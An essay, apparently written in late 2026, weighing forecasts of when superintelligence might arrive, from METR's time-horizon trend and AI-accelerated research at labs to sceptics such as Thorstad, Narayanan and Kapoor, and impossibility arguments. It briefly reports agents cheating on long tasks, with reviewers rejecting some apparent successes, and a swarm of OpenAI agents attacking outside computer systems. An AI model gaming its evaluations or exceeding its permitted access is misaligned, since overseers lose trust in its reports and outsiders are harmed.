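The best-known evidence on speed comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers paid skilled professionals to complete software tasks and recorded how long they took. They then gave over a hundred such tasks to AI agents and, for each agent, fitted a curve that predicts its chance of success from the time a task took people. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people do. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on a third of the tasks near that length, always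 failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR first estimated that time horizons, the length of tasks AI models can complete, doubled every seven months, according to *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of early 2026 data. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's later estimate for the period since 2023 as 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could by then finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

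That was faster than a well-informed forecaster expected. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. By March she had written *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), because a model released in February already had a horizon of about 12 hours. A 40-hour work week is at the upper end of her range, although the new figure comes from a changed set of tasks.

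If agents can manage tasks of H hours and this length doubles every d months, they will reach a month-long task, about 167 working hours, in d × log₂(167/H) months. With H = 40 and d = 3.6, the length has to grow 4.2-fold, which takes 2.06 doublings, or 7.4 months. Counting from METR's November update, they would get there in July 2027.

Both inputs are open to dispute. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured agents on the company's own research work. In October they succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so they have an even chance on real tasks of roughly two hours, not forty. The pace is also uncertain, so the table includes both METR's original doubling time of seven months and the recent figure.

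| Starting length (H) | Doubling time (d) | Months needed | Month-long tasks by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours, METR's test tasks | 3.6 months | 7.4 | July 2027 |
| 40 hours, METR's test tasks | 7 months | 14.4 | early 2028 |
| 2 hours, OpenAI's research tasks | 3.6 months | 23.0 | autumn 2028 |
| 2 hours, OpenAI's research tasks | 7 months | 44.7 | summer 2030 |

At the faster pace, a twentyfold disagreement about what AI can do today moves the date by only 16 months, so people who trust the trend aren't much troubled by evidence that current agents are worse than they look. OpenAI's figures also give the trend some support. In March agents succeeded on 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October on 35% of tasks twice as long, so the length they could handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months.

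Ramez Naam disagrees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he finds that agents doing real work can complete tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI with 80% reliability. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than the METR trend implies. If he is right about the growth, the gap between tests and real work is widening, and adding a few doublings won't close it. His 80% threshold is reasonable, because someone handing over a research project needs more than an even chance of success. But four or five months is a short time to establish a slower trend.

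The sum also assumes that d stays fixed, but some people who use it expect d to rise and others expect it to fall. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer rapidly increase the share of computing that goes to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error with rewards. The AI Futures Project expects AI-assisted research to shorten the doubling time. And the sum treats METR's tasks as a fair sample of work, but METR describes them as "cleaner" than real jobs. They come with clear instructions and a score that a program can compute, and a "two-hour" task is one that would take a new hire two hours, not an expert who knows the project. Agents also cheat, and according to Metavert, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

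Even a correct forecast would only give the date when AI could complete month-long software tasks with a 50% success rate. Such an AI would still be far from exceeding humans in virtually all domains. The date matters to people who expect superintelligence within years because that AI might take over much of AI research.

### Mathematics and judgment

The most striking results of 2026 came from mathematics. Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed that had been perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in his weekly newsletter, *AI #196*, that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof, written in the proof-checking language Lean, from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Genewein and colleagues list other results, including a proof that solutions to a version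 of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. They also argue that if costs keep falling, almost anyone could launch a run like these for a few dollars.

Mathematics is well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check a proof. Whether a research direction was a good choice, however, may not be known for years. METR's November update also tested this kind of work. Its researchers asked models to design new evaluations of AI and judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told reporters he wasn't surprised.

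Whether superintelligence is near therefore depends a good deal on which parts of AI research resemble mathematics. Much of it does, since it consists of code that either runs or doesn't and experiments with measurable results. But somebody has to decide which experiments are worth the computing power. If AI automates everything except that decision, research will speed up only until it is limited by how fast people can decide.

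### AI research inside the companies

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they considered a range of 1.3 to 3 times plausible and estimated that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. They were confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused it. They also saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though they had little confidence in this finding.

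The public can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the researchers found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The researchers also warn that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent one look fast. Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't resolve the conflict between this finding and METR's reading without the redacted evidence.

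Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure in informal polls, estimating that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company equally. A researcher who writes code in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the experiment to run.

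OpenAI published more data and reached a milder conclusion. On a measure similar to METR's, it found only a small increase in its rate of progress, Mother Jones reports. Its researchers nevertheless use AI heavily. The median researcher's daily use in October would have cost $2,400 at list prices, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000 worth. OpenAI also asked them what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff.

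Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves finished models to users. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that they often need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to fix. So if Altman meant in July that AI has started to accelerate AI research, OpenAI's figures support that claim, but they don't show a loop that runs without people.

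### The AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project is the best-known group that turns this evidence into dates. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote an imagined history of the years up to 2026 in 2021. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a reader who missed the publication date could mistake the piece for a slightly garbled account of what happened. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo, and he left in 2024. In 2025 his group published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI automates AI research and a fast take-off follows.

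In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario and found events running at roughly 70% to 90% of its pace. The scenario's predictions about the automation of coding in early 2026 had held up well. The group had wrongly expected China to merge its AI projects by the middle of the year.

The group's simplest forecasting model uses three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers 2 times as fast, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that a company would have an Automated Coder when the speed-up reached 20. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. That gives a date around May 2028. If the true speed-up was only 1.04, which he thought was about the lowest plausible value, the same calculation gives the spring of 2030. The group also made forecasts from time horizons and company revenue, and took some comfort from the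 agreement among all three methods. However, the same few people chose the parameters for all three and admit that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, which makes the agreement weaker evidence.

Their dates have moved a lot. In spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he still gave only even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone, before 2029. Then METR published its findings on Anthropic. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the gain, AI alone multiplies the pace by about 2^0.8, or 1.7. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this multiplier put actual progress five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in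 2027.

One heavily redacted report thus led a careful group to move its forecast date by a year or more in under three months. The change may have been right, but another report could reverse it as quickly. Others following the same evidence put the odds lower. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 not far below 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility.

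### What surveys add

Surveys of AI researchers cover many more people and give later dates. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues when unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task. Their combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the 50% date at 2060, but the surveys Bostrom used in 2014 had put it between 2040 and 2050, so the 2023 date was close to that of a decade before. All of these surveys predate the evidence from 2025 and 2026, so they are a poor guide to what researchers would say now.

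The 2023 survey also asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, and the 50% date was 2116. An AI that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job, so the two questions should have similar answers, but the answers are 69 years apart. Wesney (2026), in *The Most Likely Timeline to AGI*, blames differences like this on definitions and thinks most disputes about timelines are really about what AGI means. That may be part of it, but a gap this large also suggests that many respondents had no settled view and reacted to the wording. They may have thought of nurses and judges when asked about "every occupation" and of tests when asked about "every task."

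A survey median also depends on who answers. As with the surveys Bostrom used, people who take the subject seriously may be more likely to reply, which would make the median date too early. Selection can also bias results the other way. A METR study found that AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, but METR thought this result was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

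The forecasters with the earliest dates are not fully independent. Mother Jones describes the AI safety community as a small world in which, for instance, Cotra and Christiano are married to each other. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and one co-author of the Anthropic report received and declined a job offer from the company during the project. These ties don't make the forecasts wrong, but several alarming statements in one month, largely in response to the same METR report, should count for less than the same number of independent judgments.

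### What this camp infers about responsibility

If superintelligence may arrive in 2027 or 2028, the people who can influence it already hold the relevant jobs. A student who plans to enter AI policy in 2032 would be too late. For this camp, the duty to shape superintelligence falls mainly on company leaders, researchers and current officials. Christiano has called for a pause until security and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) are in much better shape. At OpenAI, the time researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September.

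This camp also infers that ordinary institutions may act too late. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic were quick for an audit, but if task lengths double every 3.6 months, they grow by about 60% in that time. Investigators also need a company's permission to get in, and legislators are still working out requirements for independent audits. OpenAI itself argues that governments should require the companies to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up its own development.

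The weakness of this reasoning is that it can justify haste. Somebody who is sure superintelligence will arrive in 2027 may use up money, trust and political goodwill that people would badly need if it arrived in 2035. Mowshowitz, who is about as worried as anyone, objects both to plans that need more time than 2027 allows and to plans that would fail if the crucial events came later.

The early dates also don't show that superintelligence is unstoppable. In August the AI Futures Project decided that all its forecasts would assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. In the same update it extended its model to predict the effect of policies that limit computing power for AI development.

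## People who expect it much later

People who expect superintelligence much later usually agree that AI will keep improving, and some agree that it may reach the human level this century. Forecasts of superintelligence in 2027 or 2028 assume that AI will speed up AI research and keep doing so as it improves. People who expect it later either doubt that this acceleration will last or think that what happens in a few laboratories will take decades to change much outside them. Most of them avoid naming a year.

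### The case against runaway growth

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a detailed case against an intelligence explosion in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but he rejects the claim that self-improving machines will then far surpass us, because it requires so much growth. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. In one of Bostrom's models, it doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks a claim of such rapid growth starts out improbable and needs a great deal of evidence.

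He uses world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, as a warning example. A famous 1960 model extrapolated hyperbolic growth to an infinite population by 2026. It is now late 2026, and the 2019 United Nations projection he cites has the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad also gives several reasons to expect intelligence to level off. One is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where people catch the easy fish early and the rest live deeper and bite less. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty new drugs approved by American regulators. In the 2000s, it produced less than one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but between 1971 and 2014 the research needed for each doubling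 grew eighteenfold. Over some 21 doublings, each one took on average about 14% more research than the one before.

Even if each improvement takes more work than the last, that doesn't by itself stop an intelligence explosion, because the researchers may be improving too. Suppose AI does all the research and the first step of improvement takes 12 months. How long each later step takes depends on how much more work it needs than the one before, and how much more work the improved AI can do in the same time.

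| Work needed, against the previous step | AI's output, against the previous step | Second step | Third step | Tenth step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2 times | 18 months | 27 months | 38 years |
| 1.14 times | 2 times | 7 months | 4 months | 2 days |
| 1.14 times | 1.1 times | 12.4 months | 12.9 months | 17 months |

In the top row, growth slows badly, and ten steps take 113 years. The middle row uses the chip industry's rate of increasing difficulty, but growth still explodes, with any number of steps fitting into about two years and four months. The bottom row has the same difficulty but a smaller gain in the AI's output, and growth slows again. Thorstad's argument therefore requires both that ideas get harder to find and that improved AI gains research ability more slowly than the difficulty rises.

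The chip figures do more to weaken Bostrom's model of an intelligence explosion, which assumes that each improvement becomes easier as the machine gets more intelligent. He supports this by claiming that computing capacity has doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant.

Results in mathematics have weakened the fishing argument somewhat. In October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems, using an average of three hours per problem of what Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #189*, calls Pro-level computing. Many of the problems left after decades of human work were therefore hard for people but not hard in themselves. But AI also solves the easiest remaining problems first, and nobody knows yet whether the next 90 will take three hours each or three thousand.

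### Bottlenecks, physics and hardware

Growth can also slow because one part of a process won't speed up. If a tenth of a program's running time can't be shortened, the program can never run more than ten times faster. Thorstad applies this to self-improving AI, which needs mines, factories, equipment and power stations as well as clever designs. The evidence from Anthropic fits his argument fairly well, since the company's pace rose far less than employees guessed their own had.

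Some bottlenecks do ease, however. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff typed its code on laptops between 2021 and 2023, and AI agents now write entire files. Bottlenecks are a good reason to doubt a thousandfold acceleration but a weak reason to doubt a twofold one, and a twofold acceleration that lasted for years would still bring superintelligence much closer.

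Physical limits are another obstacle. According to Thorstad, the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing them closer makes them harder to cool, and a new chip factory costs billions. None of the results of 2025 or 2026 has refuted this. AI companies have got round these limits by buying more chips, which works only as long as they have the money. The limits are still a poor guide to dates, since AI has kept improving while progress in shrinking transistors has slowed.

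His remaining objection is that extra hardware adds little intelligence. The survey he relies on, by Thompson and colleagues, covers chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and he doubts anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

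Later events have weakened this objection more than the others. Thorstad invited his opponents to produce a plausible measure of performance that consistently rises exponentially, and said nobody had. METR's time horizons, published the year after his paper, are a reasonable candidate, since the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling. His chess example also depends on the choice of units. In chess ratings, each 400-point increase in the gap between two players multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten, so linear growth in ratings means exponential growth in odds.

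He could fairly answer that a machine that finishes tasks ten times as long isn't ten times as intelligent. Which row of the table is right depends on how much each improvement in AI adds to its ability to do AI research, and the best public evidence on that is METR's heavily redacted report on Anthropic.

Prinz, in his reply to Chalmers, is doubtful for other reasons. Thorstad lists him among the critics who question whether general intelligence is a coherent idea, though Chalmers's argument doesn't depend on that idea. Prinz also suspects that humans will destroy themselves first. This is a reason to think superintelligence will never arrive rather than arrive late, but it is a stronger reason if superintelligence is far off. If war, disease and environmental collapse together had a 0.1% chance each year of ending technological civilisation, the total chance would be 1% over ten years and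 about 18% over two centuries. So someone who expects superintelligence in 2226 has more reason to work on those dangers than someone who expects it next year.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus less on how fast AI improves than on how slowly people put it to use. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they call AI "normal" to mean that people can keep control of it as a tool, that its large effects will take decades, and that past technologies are a good guide to what to expect from it. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean minor. They regard superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, as incoherent.

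*AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes inventing a method, turning it into products, getting individuals to adopt the products, and reorganising work around them. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, illustrated the last stage with factories. Owners who just replaced a steam engine with an electric generator gained little. They took 40 years to work out that electricity could deliver power wherever a machine stood, and to rebuild factories around the assembly line. Change is similarly slow in hospitals today. The AI Futures Project, replying in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, quotes the essay's example of a widely sold tool for detecting sepsis that missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals.

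Narayanan updated the argument in a July 2026 talk, saying that reorganisation hadn't really begun even in software engineering, where AI has spread fastest. His team had also measured reliability separately from accuracy. An agent that scores 70% might always succeed on seven tasks in ten, so a company can safely give it those seven. Or it might fail unpredictably three times in ten on every task, which makes it close to useless unsupervised. Over about two years, accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

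This is good evidence that economic effects will lag, and nothing in 2026 has overturned it. But it concerns when superintelligence would matter to most people, while the forecast concerns when somebody will build it. A machine that outperformed humans in virtually every domain would be a superintelligence from the day it first ran, even if hospitals never adopted it.

Slow adoption delays the building of superintelligent AI only if invention has to wait for adoption. According to *Lab vs. Life*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it does, because AI learns from use in the world, so each round of progress must wait for people to deploy the last one widely. *Lab vs. Life* also gives the objection that an AI might pick up general skills, such as planning, by becoming superb at tasks it can practise in a laboratory, and then improve elsewhere without much feedback.

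Narayanan also separates four achievements that people often confuse: AI that builds its own successor, AI that thinks like a human, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He says none of them implies any other. An AI might build its successor by trying thousands of small variations and keeping the ones that work, a process engineers have automated for years. A superintelligence would still need clinical trials to cure a disease, and these often take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients. He adds that some tasks have limits no intelligence can pass. Nobody will forecast the exact weather a year ahead, for example, because tiny errors in the starting data grow too quickly.

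Narayanan's claim that humans can remain "the superintelligences of the future" depends on a different standard from the one most forecasters use. He thinks that learning and tools, rather than biology, limit what people can do, so better AI makes people more capable too. To count as superintelligent, a machine would therefore have to beat people who are using AI. Genewein and colleagues instead compare AI with human experts who have only the technology of 2010, so superintelligence could arrive by their standard before it arrived by his.

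He says the framework holds unless some discontinuity, such as self-improvement, makes the future unlike the past. He isn't very worried about such a discontinuity, but it is exactly what people who expect superintelligence within years predict.

### Where feedback is quick

Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, argues in a Bloomberg column reprinted by News India Times that AI advances fastest where its answers can be checked quickly. That would explain both its astonishing year in mathematics and its slow progress in hospitals. Mathematics, coding and weather forecasting have plenty of data, rapid feedback and clear right answers. Cancer researchers must wait years for living bodies to respond, and intelligence can help them choose better experiments but can't shorten the wait. Since people apply AI first where feedback is best, he expects it to be less valuable on the problems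 that remain.

One of Mukunda's examples is the race to fly in 1903. Samuel Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers', but his plane fell into the Potomac. The Wrights had tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel. He also notes that the laboratory at Los Alamos, with its famous physicists, accounted for 4% of the cost of the Manhattan Project, while 80% went to the plants that made uranium and plutonium.

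Doubts about AI's ability to do AI research concern open-ended work rather than coding. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a clever test of this. The researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had the papers' authors grade the results. The agents could not look up the answers, and the graders knew the problems intimately. Narayanan and Kapoor published an account of the test in August, titled *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The test covered only two papers, and agents improve every few months, so the finding may not hold for long.

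Mowshowitz said in October that AIs are good at "the type of research taste we can measure." If so, AIs have already learned part of what looked like judgment, and the argument from feedback will apply to fewer skills each year. It remains strong for medicine, politics and anything else that depends on waiting for people or bodies to react. Superintelligence as Bostrom defines it has to excel in nearly all of these fields. So the argument doesn't make a superhuman AI researcher in the next few years less likely, but it gives some reason to expect a longer gap between that researcher and full superintelligence.

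### Whether a distant problem can wait

If superintelligence is a century away, perhaps people alive now don't need to deal with it. Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, argued that nobody should delay AI research because of the control problem, Bostrom's term for the difficulty of controlling what a superintelligence would do. He accepted that the problem was unsolved, but he distinguished unsolved problems that people can reasonably expect to solve from those they can't. In 2016 no battery could take an electric car 600 kilometres, but planners could sensibly assume that one soon would because batteries were steadily improving. By contrast, nobody should build cages on the assumption that someone will bring back a live Tyrannosaurus from the Cretaceous.

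Agar grouped the control problem with the batteries because he expected machines to become able to act in the world only gradually. Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city but couldn't plan a trip there. He thought the first machines to pursue their own goals would be clumsy, so people would notice and correct bad behaviour, as parents do with children.

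Events have partly supported Agar's view. When a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems, people noticed and still had time to react. But Amodei reacted by asking for the slowdown that Agar thought unnecessary. Agar also imagined programmers finding and rewriting the "offending lines of code", but today's systems learn their behaviour from data and contain no such lines. His battery comparison also works against his conclusion that we shouldn't worry much. Batteries improved because thousands of engineers worked on them, so it is reasonable to expect people to solve a problem only if some of them are working on it.

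In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, said he didn't work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that if astronomers found a large asteroid that would hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would say it was too early to worry. Governments would start work on a defence at once, because they couldn't know how long it would take to build. When to start depends on the time needed as well as the time left. If superintelligence will arrive in 2080 and making it safe could take anywhere from 10 to 60 years, the cautious starting date was 2020.

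Russell also objected to the comparison with Mars. Nobody is moving billions of people there, while companies are putting enormous resources into more capable AI. He thought a closer parallel would be a plan to move humanity to Mars with no thought of what people would breathe, drink or eat there. He argued this even though he guessed that superintelligent AI was about eighty years away.

His reply shows that distance in time is no excuse by itself, but not that early work would help. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and weight decades ahead, but nobody in 2019 could describe the AI of 2080. Thorstad argues that safety methods for earlier rule-based expert systems might be largely irrelevant to today's learning systems, and that today's methods might be just as irrelevant to whatever comes next.

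### Which work to do early

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, addressed this problem in a 2014 essay on when to work on reducing existential risk. He called the difficulty nearsightedness, because the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help. This favours waiting, but Ord argued that several kinds of work do more good when people do them early. Changing the direction of a field is easier before it has grown large. People who acquire skills early can use them for longer. A field that doubles in size every five years is 64 times as large after thirty, so the effects of early recruiting compound. Some work has to happen in sequence, so thirty researchers can't do in one year what takes one researcher thirty. Ord recommended putting more effort into direction, skills and growth over the following decade, and leaving more of the detailed research on particular risks until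 later.

Someone who expects superintelligence in 2080 should favour a new doctoral programme, because the students' understanding may still be useful after several changes of technology have made any particular safety method obsolete. The programme would be of little use to someone who expects superintelligence in 2027, who should work on existing systems instead.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a timing problem in governing technology. Early on, a technology is easy to steer, but people don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is so much a part of the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was a British royal commission on the motor car in the 1900s, which thought the worst problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. The social effects of AI are similarly hard to foresee.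 Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario got the technology largely right, but its predictions about social effects mostly didn't point in the right direction, as he conceded and as Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) note in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*.

Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that people can reverse once they learn more, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend something similar. They say that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, so people can shape it at many points and can worry less about how fast the laboratories move. If adoption takes decades, Collingridge's dilemma is less severe, because harms will show up in the first firms to adopt AI while most of the economy can still choose differently.

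Kapoor and Narayanan granted in May 2026, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, that an attacker can skip the slow process of adoption, such as reorganising a factory. They proposed making society more resilient, with defences in many places, instead of relying on governments to stop companies from releasing powerful models. They object that such restrictions limit people on the basis of harms that haven't happened, and put the burden on companies rather than on the people who misuse their products. Their argument is more persuasive about fraud and hacking, from which a society can recover, than about a superintelligence that could do permanent damage.

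Some early steps to shape AI don't depend on a forecast. Narayanan thinks a world in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would be a disaster for dignity and democracy, even if the systems were perfectly aligned. A legislature could ban this now without knowing what AI will be like in 2060.

### Whether a late date can cancel the duty

Thorstad offers the best reason for leaving the problem to later generations. They will know more, have more money and, if all goes well, face fewer urgent problems such as extreme poverty. This matters a great deal for a donor choosing today between malaria nets and research on superintelligence.

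To cancel the duty completely, though, the argument also needs superintelligence to be reliably late and nothing people do now to carry over. Hardly anyone is entitled to be that confident of a late date. Thorstad himself argues only that an intelligence explosion is unlikely. Someone who gives a 10% chance to superintelligence before 2035 and 90% to some time after 2060 has about a tenth as much reason to prepare for the next decade as someone certain it will come before 2035. A tenth is still a lot when humans could lose control of the world. The second condition fails too, because the kinds of work Ord recommends doing early would carry over, unless people now can't affect the far future at all.

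Another difficulty with leaving the problem to later generations is that the reason for waiting never runs out. People in 2040 could say that people in 2060 will be richer and better informed, and people in 2060 could say the same about 2080. That reason therefore can't be used to decide when to stop waiting. Russell's rule can, but it requires an estimate of how long the solution will take, and somebody has to do the work of making that estimate early.

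A late date reduces what any one person owes. A doctor who treats malaria and expects superintelligence in 2150 does nothing wrong by continuing that work. The remaining obligation is mostly collective. Some people should understand the problem, train successors, watch for signs that the date is moving closer, and argue against choices that would be hard to undo. Even Agar, who put the worry on a par with fear of an alien invasion, thought it good that some people were working on it.

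## People who doubt it can be built

If nobody can build superintelligence, nobody has a duty to prepare for it. People who expect it in 2027 and people who expect it in 2150 both assume that humans can build it. Some philosophers, cognitive scientists and computer scientists doubt this, for different reasons. Some think a computer couldn't be a mind, and others think engineers could never reproduce a mind, whatever it is. Others object that "more intelligent than humans" has no clear meaning, or expect only that today's methods will fall short. A proof that no machine can match a human mind would settle the question, but if today's methods fall short, people may find better ones.

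### Gödel, Dreyfus and Searle

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas used a theorem of Kurt Gödel's to argue that a human mind is more than any machine. The theorem concerns formal systems, which use fixed rules to derive theorems from fixed axioms, much as a computer program would. For any consistent system strong enough to do simple arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a formula that means, in effect, "This formula is unprovable in the system." If the system proved the formula, the formula would be false, and Lucas assumed that a consistent system proves only truths. So the system can't prove the formula, which makes it true. Lucas argued that people can see that the formula is true although the machine can't prove it, so people can do something the machine can't.

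*Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes Lucas to reject his argument. But the physicist Roger Penrose defended it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), and Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) still counts it among the serious challenges to the idea that the mind is a computer.

The usual objection is that people can see the formula is true only if they know the system is consistent, and they can't be certain that their own reasoning is sound. An old joke uses the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone except Lucas can assert it without contradicting themselves, but that doesn't mean they have a better kind of mind than he does.

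In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) give a version of the argument that does hold. They imagine an AI that examines computer programs and answers "always halts", "doesn't always halt" or "don't know". The AI is accurate if it never gives a wrong verdict, and trusted if people assume it is accurate. They then construct a trick program that takes as input another program and a full record of the AI examining that program. If the record is genuine and ends in "always halts", the trick program runs the other program and returns a different output. Otherwise it stops at once.

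If the AI is accurate, the trick program always halts, because it only runs programs that the AI has correctly found to halt. But the AI can never reach that verdict itself. If it did, someone could give the trick program a copy of itself and the record of that verdict, and the program would have to return an output different from the one it returns, which is impossible. So people who trust the AI can prove something that the AI can't.

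People have this advantage only if they trust the AI never to be wrong, because without that trust they have no proof that the trick program halts. Panigrahy and Sharan say they aren't trying to separate human reasoning from every AI, as Lucas and Penrose were. Under their strict standard, an AI also falls short of human-level reasoning if it misses a single problem that a person can provably solve. Superintelligence doesn't require perfection, so a machine could fail on every trick program of this sort and still be superintelligent.

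Lucas's limit also leaves nearly all of mathematics open to machines. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude and Levent Alpöge found is a formal derivation, which Lucas accepted that a machine could produce. The proof therefore doesn't refute him, but it suggests that his limit might not hinder a machine much.

Chalmers replies more generally that an AI need not be a computer in the ordinary sense. Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but he still regards it as a mechanical system, so engineers might one day build a device that exploits the same processes. This reply preserves the claim that superintelligence is possible but weakens the case for expecting it soon. If Penrose were right, companies would need a kind of hardware that nobody knows how to design, and the computing power they are buying now would help little.

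In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that human thought doesn't work by following explicit logical rules, which is what AI researchers at the time mostly wrote for machines. Chalmers points out that this view leaves room for a mechanical brain that runs on something below the level of rules, such as a network of simple connected units. Dreyfus was largely right about rules, and the field got past his objection by replacing them with networks of this kind, which the leading AI systems of 2026 are built from.

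John Searle's objection would apply even to a perfect copy. He imagined sitting in a room and answering Chinese messages by following a rulebook for the symbols. His answers might satisfy a Chinese speaker even though he understood none of them, so he concluded that a program could behave intelligently without understanding anything. Ned Block made a similar argument. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence by behaviour, since a machine could design a weapon without understanding it. If anything, Searle's view raises the stakes, because most people would think it worse to be replaced by machines with no inner life than by beings who could enjoy the world.

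### Whether anyone could copy a brain

Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics and still conclude that human-level AI is impossible. Jobst Landgrebe founded an AI company, and Barry Smith is a philosopher. They mean "not ever", and they say the same of a machine with the general abilities of a crow. Their argument runs:

1. Human-level AI needs technology at least comparable to human intelligence.
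2. The only way to engineer it is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The brain and nervous system are a complex system.
6. So human-level AI is impossible.

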